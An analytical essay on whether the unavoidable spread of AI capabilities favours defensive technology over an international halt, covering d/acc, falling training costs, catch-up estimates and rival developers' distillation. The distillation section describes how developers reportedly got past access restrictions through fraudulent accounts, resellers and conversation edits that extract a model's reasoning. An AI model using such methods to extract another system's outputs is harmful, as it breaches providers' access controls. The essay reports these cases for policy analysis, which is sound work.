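# Does the inevitable spread of AI favour defence over a halt?

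## The argument in brief, and the terms it needs

Some writers on AI policy conclude that if dangerous AI capabilities will spread whatever governments decide, societies should put their effort into defences and give up on stopping AI development. Others, chiefly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, answer that governments can still agree to stop development, and that no defence would hold against the systems AI companies hope to build next.

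Much of the dispute comes from how developers make AI models. A company trains a model by using a large cluster of computers to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. Training is expensive, but the finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who obtains it and has suitable hardware can run the model. A competitor who never sees the file can often train a comparable model some time later for less money.

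### Terms

The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. A *fixed capability* is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice break into a power grid, that stays the same as the frontier advances. *Proliferation*, or spread, is growth in the number of people and groups who can use a given capability, and a non-proliferation policy is meant to limit that number. Capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or *open weights*, which anyone can then download, run and alter.

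A *halt* is a stop to the development of more capable general AI, usually by international agreement, while existing systems stay in use. Under *restricted access*, development continues, but a company or government limits who may use the newest systems. Most people who support a halt do so because they fear *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

The *offence–defence balance* is how the resources needed to attack successfully compare with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. It can vary by field, and a society can improve it by blocking attacks or recovering from them quickly. Policy writers call the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm *resilience*. *Defensive acceleration* means advancing defensive technologies faster than those that help attackers.

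The term d/acc comes from Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). It appeared a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological growth in October 2023, when a movement calling itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was making a similar case online. Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, shared much of their enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". Buterin credited the underlying idea, differential technology development, to the effective altruism movement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed it in 2002, partly on the premise that nobody can probably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential.

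Buterin sorted the defensive technologies into four fields: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security, and information, where people may not agree on who the attacker is. His favourite example was Switzerland, whose mountains make invasion hard and so let power stay with its cantons. Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) makes explicit that the technologies must tilt the balance towards defence without giving central authorities more power, which rules out protecting people through mass surveillance. In 2024 the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin for its podcast, and the host announced that the incubator Entrepreneur First had opened a programme for start-ups working on defensive technology.

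### The seven steps

The argument from inevitable spread to defence runs as follows.

1. The cost of reaching a given capability falls every year.
2. Rivals soon match what the leader has shown.
3. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has released.
4. So every capability spreads.
5. No halt can prevent this at a bearable cost.
6. Societies can make their defences good enough in time.
7. So defence is the option to choose.

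Steps 1 to 3 are claims about what happens after somebody has reached a capability. Costs fall for those who come second, rivals copy a result that already exists, and weights must exist before anyone can release them. Together these claims support step 4 in one sense, because many more people will probably be able to use today's frontier capabilities later. They don't show that anyone will reach the next level, which is what a halt would try to prevent.

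Ruling out a halt therefore requires step 5, which needs separate evidence about chips, inspections and politics. Falling costs make a halt harder to enforce, because each year more groups could afford a forbidden training run, but how much harder depends on what enforcement involves.

Step 6 needs separate support, because a capability that spreads to everyone reaches both attackers and defenders, and its spread does not determine who gains more. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how AI capabilities relate to computing power and capital, illustrates this with software. One model may be better at finding flaws, which can help attackers, while another is better at writing patches or spotting intrusions, and the outcome depends on how these abilities interact. In biology, *Small models, big threats* (2026) raises the possibility that designing and releasing a bioweapon with AI's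 help is much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some thirty governments, describes present resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested" and treats the balance between offensive and defensive AI as uncertain.

A little arithmetic shows what steps 5 and 6 contribute. Suppose that defences alone would avert a catastrophe with probability *p* and at cost *D*. A halt alone would avert it with probability *q* and at cost *H*, counting the benefits of better AI that people would forgo. The catastrophe itself would cost *L*. Defence then has the lower expected cost only when

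(*q* − *p*) × *L* < *H* − *D*.

In these terms, step 5 is the claim that *q* is small or *H* enormous, and step 6 is the claim that *p* is high. Without both claims, the inequality can favour either policy. If the loss from the catastrophe would be a hundred times the extra burden of a halt, the halt is better if its chance of success is more than one percentage point higher than that of defence. People thinking of computer intrusions and people thinking of human extinction give *L* very different values, and they often disagree about *p* for the same reason. The comparison also assumes that a government must choose between the two policies, but it could pursue both, and a delay gives defenders more time.

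Some writers who accept something like inevitability reach other conclusions. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, held that people cannot prevent superintelligence forever. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the group nonetheless proposed delaying it until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

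### Who holds which steps

Few of the writers whose work supports the argument accept all of it, and Buterin is the clearest example. In 2023 he came close to claiming the strongest form of inevitability. He wrote that somebody would eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government could detect and stop every small group working on its own processors. In *d/acc: one year later* he added that standing still is unstable in any world short of totalitarianism, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He also guessed that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He considered nuclear non-proliferation a success so far, but of a kind that cannot last for ever.

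Buterin does not draw the conclusion in step 7 for superintelligence, however. After listing his defensive technologies in 2023, he wrote that they did not yet address superintelligence. His long-run answer was to join human minds more closely to AI, beginning with brain–computer interfaces. He also asked whether outright bans on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than plans to put one body in charge of it. In nine small online polls he ran, a majority preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly with a ten-year lead, whichever monopolist he proposed.

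By January 2025 critics from the AI safety community had told Buterin that speeding up good technologies would not be enough if superintelligence could arrive within a few years. He called this the most compelling objection he had met. In response he proposed liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a mechanism in industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He regarded both as temporary measures to buy time for defences. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) says, "Slowing down superintelligent AI is still good." He would rather superintelligence came in ten years than three, and in thirty than ten, and he thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was the least intrusive way to delay it.

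Buterin is more hopeful than most about step 6. He expects computer security to favour defenders in the end, though he concedes that many experts in the field disagree and that his arguments are speculative. He also treats the spread of AI as an argument for defence, whereas most people treat it as the problem defence must solve. He argues that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so some spread of technology protects the balance of power. He does not conclude from this that anyone should speed up frontier AI development.

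Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes the most careful argument from falling costs. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) replies to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts the danger but argues that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so a regime to contain it would have to grow more invasive while it grew less effective. She would use the time before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it.

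Toner is therefore arguing against indefinite restriction of access, which is a different policy from a halt. She limits her argument to misuse by people. She separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, and says her case does not apply to the frontier or to the risk that AI systems themselves take control. She also sees promise in chip-level controls as a way to verify agreements between the United States and China. She does not claim that defences will be good enough. If AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She accepts steps 1 to 4 for misuse, and a modest version of step 7 in which adaptation is a better bet than clamping down.

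The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to making the whole argument. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that rivals, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. They consider a non-proliferation regime brittle because it depends on one chokepoint, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could break it, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. As a precedent for step 6, they point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders ended up relying on them.

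Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan attach a condition to step 6. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to be at real risk, and they fault the American government for investing too little. They welcome some measures that give defenders more time, including voluntary tests before a model's release. Their deeper disagreement with advocates of a halt is about the danger itself. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they called superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea. A reader who agrees with them has little reason to want a halt, whether or not one is feasible.

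The International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argues mainly from steps 2 and 3. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, on its blog Truth on the Market, says AI is more like malware than uranium because it is hard to contain, easy to adapt and most dangerous at the point of use. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) wrote that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by a matter of quarters, and that weights can be copied at almost no cost. He concluded that defensive AI must be widely available, since a subscription at $200 a month cannot protect billions of devices. This shows that cheap defences are needed, but not that they would be enough. Stout also complained that the industry puts far more effort into demonstrating attacks than into defence. He opposes export controls and bans on open-weight models, and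 wants AI companies to police access to their own systems closely.

Some commentators conclude directly from the spread of AI that stopping it is futile. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says that "knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented" and recommends controlling the most dangerous uses of AI instead. Its example dates from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and remarked that rival systems could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the models stayed offline for 18 days. It argues that restricting one model does not contain a capability, and that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight alternatives.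 In this case, though, one government acted against one company while every competitor carried on, and an international halt would bind the competitors too.

### The case against

MIRI rejects step 5, and for superintelligence it also rejects step 6. Its researchers expect a superintelligence built with anything like present understanding to cause human extinction, which would leave no defenders to recover and adapt. They have drafted an international agreement to prevent one, and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, makes the public case. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names ControlAI, PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky among a minority who ask whether people could simply decline to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence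 until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

Many researchers in between these positions want both defences and limits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that preparing for misuse is necessary because no safeguard catches everything, but that this preparation must reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them. On that view, step 6 can be partly true without step 7 following from it.

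Advocates of a halt also argue that believing AI's spread is inevitable can itself prevent a halt. If enough officials believe that no halt can work, none of them will negotiate one, and step 5 will come true for that reason alone. Bourgon's appearance on the podcast Clearer Thinking included a discussion of whether such resignation is part of the danger.

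## How the cost of reaching a given capability falls

Step 1 of the argument holds that reaching a given capability gets cheaper every year, and the record so far supports this. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite both examples and attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and more efficient training.

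Chipmakers sell more computation per dollar each year. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and a model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP per dollar improves by about 1.3× a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how governments could check that others keep to an AI agreement.

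Training gets more efficient when developers reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. They can improve the algorithms, as when they replaced older network designs with the transformer, which today's language models use. They can improve the data, for instance by filtering out poor web text or adding examples written by other models. They can also do more *post-training*, which is further training after the main run (*pre-training*), such as teaching a model to reason step by step before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the expert review, describes such enhancements as cheap and within reach of groups with few resources.

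Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that hardware and software gains multiply. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many FLOP as it did last year and a training run needs a third as many, the run's price falls by a factor of 3.9.

The dispute is over *catch-up progress*, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. This measure excludes hardware prices. It also differs from frontier progress, which depends on how much further the leading developers can get with better methods.

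### A worked example

Suppose the first model to reach some capability took *C*₀ FLOP to train, and the requirement then falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years the training compute needed is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ.

A group that can afford *B* FLOP reaches the capability when *C*(*t*) equals *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*B*) / ln *r* years.

If a developer first reaches a capability with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a small group can afford 10²² FLOP, the requirement must fall 5,000-fold before the group can train its own version. For scale, GPT-4 was probably the first model whose training passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-3 took well over 10²² in 2020. The table gives the wait at rates of decline that researchers have estimated, first with the group's FLOP budget held constant and then with its spending held constant while hardware improves by 1.3× a year.

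| Yearly fall in compute needed (*r*) | Time for the requirement to halve | Wait, constant FLOP | Wait, constant money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 7.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 4.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 3.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 3.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |

Hardware shortens the wait by a year and a half at the slowest rate and hardly at all at the fastest. The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so having ten times as much compute would shorten it by only 2.1 years if *r* is 3 and ten months if *r* is 16. The length of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer therefore depends heavily on *r*, and researchers' estimates of *r* differ by a factor of twenty.

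### Estimates of the rate

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, made an early measurement with image classifiers. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

The standard historical estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by about 3× a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, scored by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The paper starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights, *N*, and the amount of text in its training data, *D*. It assumes that better methods have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the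 year, and fits those growth rates to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two rates together give the rate at which the compute requirement falls. The paper estimates that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months, equivalent to a fall of between 1.8× and 5.3× a year.

This figure covers only pre-training. It leaves out all gains from post-training, including fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning, so it describes the decade before reasoning models better than the present.

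Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure progress in capabilities directly. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, go out of date within a year or two as models approach full marks, so no single one covers a long period. The researchers, from the research institute Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale. On this scale they modelled a system's capability score *S* as

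*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain in score from more compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With their estimates of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, this comes to about 6× a year.

The weak point in this estimate is *k*, because measuring it requires several models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. The paper uses only three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. Because *k* is in an exponent, small errors in it cause large errors in the rate. The estimates of *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and raising it from the lower value to the higher with Δ*b* unchanged reduces the rate from about 12× to about 4×. Results across the families ranged from 1× to 50×. Other methods in the same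 paper gave central estimates from about 3× to 20×.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also used a simpler method, which they considered quite unreliable. Among models with similar scores, they picked out those that had set a new record for low training compute and measured how fast the record fell. The results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, thought this simple method was the better one, partly because it used more models than the main analysis. He also argued for including distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a more capable model, because followers can be expected to use whatever models exist. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he paired Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For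 each of a series of score thresholds, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16× fall in compute per year. A weighted average, with weights he chose by judgement, came to about 60×.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He said they were widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so measuring the fall from them would exaggerate the trend. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average dropped from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the cause, though he thought the drop was significant given that only two data points had been removed.

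Shah's broader criticism was that the method gave very different answers depending on choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher's rates ranged from about 2× at one threshold to 30,000× at another, and including the least certain compute figures produced rates above ten quadrillion. Shah also suspected that developers tune newer models more heavily to the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Scher agreed that both were important limitations and that nobody should be confident in any particular number. Taking the earlier literature into account, he estimated 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

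The two men were closer than their exchange suggested, as Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. Both then made forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model of September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute needed to train a model with a similar score would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a fall of about 13-fold, though he expected this measure to overstate true catch-up progress. The forecasts came due on 29 September 2026. Settling them requires scores from the same version of the index, and Scher expected its make-up to change.

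Anson Ho, the lead author of both earlier papers, later reviewed the literature for Epoch AI and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". He noted that one of his own papers had wrongly assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which could have made its estimate of growth much too high. He still thought the different approaches agreed too closely for it to be chance. A direct comparison also supported them. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored far higher than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×.

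The direction of the trend is well established, but its speed is uncertain. Within Ho's interval alone, the wait in the worked example could be anywhere from about two years to twelve. The records that Scher measured are more relevant to the spread of capabilities, since a follower needs only the cheapest known way to reach a level, but they are also the noisiest of the measurements.

### Who gains from cheaper training

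Falling costs help the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an *access effect*, where more groups can afford to reach a given level of capability, from a *performance effect*, where a given budget buys a more capable model. A company that already spends the most can use the same improvements to go beyond the level that others are now reaching.

The paper illustrates this with large investors, smaller companies, and individuals or academic groups, each with a constant budget. When methods improve enough to make a new capability possible, only the large investors can afford it. Smaller companies reach it later, and individuals and academic groups later still, by which time the large investors have moved on to newer capabilities.

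By the rough estimates in *Rosetta Stone*, frontier capabilities rise by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Better methods alone would raise the capabilities of a group with constant compute by about 0.3 units a year. In the worked example, the small group starts with 5,000 times less compute than the leader, which puts it 1.4 units behind. It makes up those 1.4 units in 4.8 years, but the frontier advances 2.6 units in that time. The group has gained a capability that only the leader used to have, but it is further behind the leader than when it started.

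A leader who keeps such an advantage may be able to use better models to protect others, but how much the advantage helps depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues describe *performance ceilings*, levels beyond which a better model adds little practical benefit. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and improving them further would hardly help. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, an attacker who reaches it has all the capability the task needs, however far ahead the leaders are.

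The model leaves out some factors that slow followers and some that help them. The largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which holds followers back. But followers can also use AI models they did not train, by paying for access or downloading published weights, in which case the cost of training no longer limits them.

### Training cost and running cost

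A developer pays once to train a model, but anyone who uses it pays for computing every time it runs. If training costs *T* and each task costs *c* to run, *n* tasks cost *T* + *nc* in total. Estimates of catch-up progress concern the training compute behind *T*. Someone who already has the weights pays only *nc*. For someone who trains a model and uses it heavily, the running cost may make up most of the total.

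In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the lowest prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that each model processed. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model may be cheaper per token than an older model but cost more per answer, since it writes far more. For a constant score, the price fell by about 5× a year on a test of graduate-level science and by about 12× a year on competition mathematics. The central estimate for a software engineering benchmark was also close to 5× a year, but it was based on so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

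Only part of that decline reflects better algorithms. Some of it comes from cheaper hardware, and some from companies cutting their profit margins as competition grew. To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any provider can host, so their prices should be close to what they cost to run. After they also removed the effect of hardware prices, a decline of about 3× a year remained. In the science test, the price of reaching the highest scores fell by 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by only 1.7×.

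Over the same period, running the best available model became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of getting a record score on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

Developers can reduce the compute needed to train a model by making it more expensive to run. This complicates estimates of catch-up progress, because some of the apparent savings are passed on to users as higher running costs. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was more capable than Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth of the training compute. But it wrote around seven times as much text on the same set of tests, and Scher estimates that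 running the tests cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

Scher did not think this mattered much for catastrophic misuse, because running costs are small next to what many attackers can spend. He cited a study in which developing a working cyber exploit with a language model cost about $24 per success. Shah replied that models were still a long way from being catastrophically dangerous, and that running costs matter at the edge of what they can usefully do. Scher's point seems right for an attack that depends on a few good answers, but weaker for an operation that has to keep many copies of a model working for weeks.

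### Where the estimates are weakest

Every estimate depends on figures for training compute, which companies often do not publish and outsiders have to infer. Scher's method is especially prone to error because it selects the models with the lowest figures, so an underestimate sets a new record while most overestimates have no effect. Early versions of his analysis gave rates around 200× until he found that the entries for a couple of models were wrong. Comparing models released close together can also mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a trend would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, each year.

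Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of newer models, though perhaps not by much. The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues tested whether models did better on benchmarks that companies advertise than on ones they ignore. The difference was 0.12 units, well under a year's progress, and was not statistically significant. The test does not show how well benchmark scores translate into a practical ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid.

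The records are also short. Scher's trend lines for scores of 30 and above on the index all cover less than nine months of releases. Using them to predict a 5,000-fold fall assumes that a pace seen over a few months will continue for two or three years. The formula also sets no minimum on the compute required, and nobody knows what that minimum is for a given capability.

Ho's overview also raises the question of where the gains come from. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs differ far less than that. Ho suspects that most of the improvement comes from better training data, including text generated by larger models. Researchers usually leave the larger model's compute out of the smaller model's training total. If such text accounts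 for much of the improvement, followers depend on somebody having built the larger model first, and rates measured while the frontier was moving quickly may not hold once it stops.

The most serious doubt about the worked example is whether small training runs benefit from algorithmic improvements as much as large ones do. Josephson and colleagues (2025) reviewed known improvements in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and tested several on a scaled-down GPT-2. Three that help at any scale gave a combined saving of about 3.5×. The largest gains, of 10× to 50×, came from changes such as the transformer, which reach their full value only with a lot of compute. The experiments were small and measured only prediction error in pre-training, so they give no direct evidence about post-training.

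*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures this more directly by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly lenient level of prediction error and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to runs of 10²² FLOP or more means extrapolating a long way.

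If the pattern does hold at that scale, a single value of *r* is misleading, because the requirement would fall quickly at first and then more slowly as it approached small amounts of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls by 6× a year until it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP and by 2× a year after that. In the worked example, the first stage would take 2.2 years and the second 6.6, so the small group would wait almost nine years instead of fewer than five. A well-funded company that could use 10²⁴ FLOP would still have the capability in a little over two years.

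## How rival developers catch up with the leader

Step 2 of the argument concerns the leader's closest rivals, who have large computing budgets and do not have to wait years for costs to fall. They save time and money by learning from whoever is ahead. They do this in five main ways, and a halt by the leader would affect some more than others.

### What a rival can learn, and how

Rivals first learn from the leader that something is possible. Most research ideas fail, so a company that sees a competitor succeed can devote its computing power to the same goal with much less risk. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in late 2024 and kept the details of its training secret, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025. Even if the leader stopped its research and closed its service, rivals would still know that the goal was achievable and could pursue it.

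Rival developers can also learn from published methods. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* described researchers getting close to the frontier of knowledge by reading open-access papers. The leader also learns from its rivals. *America First*, a 2026 essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American companies now build into their own models. If the leader halts, it publishes nothing new, but rivals can still read its old papers.

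Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including what did not work. According to Noema, Chinese firms have offered leading researchers salaries in the millions, and some have opened laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, started in AI at one of these laboratories. A rival can hire people even if their current employer has stopped advancing or selling access. A halt might make hiring easier, since researchers barred from frontier work at home would have a reason to leave.

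Theft also does not depend on continued progress or sales. It is the only channel that can give rivals a model the leader has never released. Stolen weights save the thief the whole cost of training, and stolen code helps train the next model.

Distillation depends on access to a stronger model. A developer collects that model's answers to a large number of questions or tasks and trains its own model on them. Because the stronger model has already found good answers, the new model can learn them at a fraction of the cost. If the leader stopped training new models but went on selling access to the old ones, as a halt would allow, rivals could keep distilling until they had learned what they could from its last model. If it also stopped selling access, they would have only the answers they had already collected and whatever open-weight models they could distil from.

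A rival can therefore reach the leader's present level through any of these channels, even if the leader makes no further progress. To get beyond that level, the rival needs something else, though former employees can help a little because they may know of promising ideas that the leader had not yet tried.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

How much Chinese developers rely on distillation became a diplomatic issue in 2026. Just Security reported that in February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. If so, copying, as well as knowing that such a model was possible, may have helped DeepSeek respond quickly to o1.

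The most detailed accusation came the same month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company does not sell its Claude models in China, but it said three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the traffic went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

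Anthropic said it had identified the developers from internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts also made unusual requests, asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

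That last detail matters for a halt because it shows that a follower wanted the leader's newest model as soon as it was available. But the evidence covers only how much the three companies collected, not how much their models improved as a result, and outsiders cannot check the account data. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it was lobbying for tighter chip export controls and argued that distillation made those controls look less effective than they were.

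None of the three companies had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of building its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it and told Chinese media that the gains came from changes to the model's design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms named on it. At the same time, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI also signed it, but Anthropic and Google did not, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026).

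When American officials raised distillation that month, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate when a company distils its own models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found that distillation from American models had moved from university experiments into mainstream industrial use. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried the review, adds that distillation is not illegal, cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and still requires advanced computing power.

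By October the American government had not put anyone on the Entity List over distillation, but the companies acted on their own. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, because they could use such edits to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

These safeguards give some indication of how much distillation matters. In late November Reuters reported that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Z.AI relied on outputs from American models enough for the safeguards to affect its schedule, though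 a single anonymous source is weak evidence. That week Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design. If that is true, Z.AI was still making progress of its own.

Distillation also helps with only part of the work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that safeguards against it would mainly slow post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models. He expected limits on computing power to matter more for the large pre-training runs that flagships need. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing this access altogether could lengthen the gap between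 its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

### What would happen if one developer stopped

Because rivals follow so quickly, many people infer that whoever stops first loses. The blog post *Pause For Thought* gives a standard version of this argument, in which America pauses, China does not, and the only difference afterwards is that China has caught up. Within a country, the companies most likely to obey a pause are the ones that care most about safety, so a badly enforced pause would hold back only them.

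MIRI accepts much of this. In its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China halted, they expect the next closest developer to catch up, probably within a couple of years. This is why they want a halt that binds everyone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument, the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, though the supporter keeps proposing one monitored jointly with China.

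A company that stopped alone would lose its lead sooner than a country would, because its competitors at home have similar chips, staff and methods. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a group pausing together. A lone pause would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that they think is missing. They said Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

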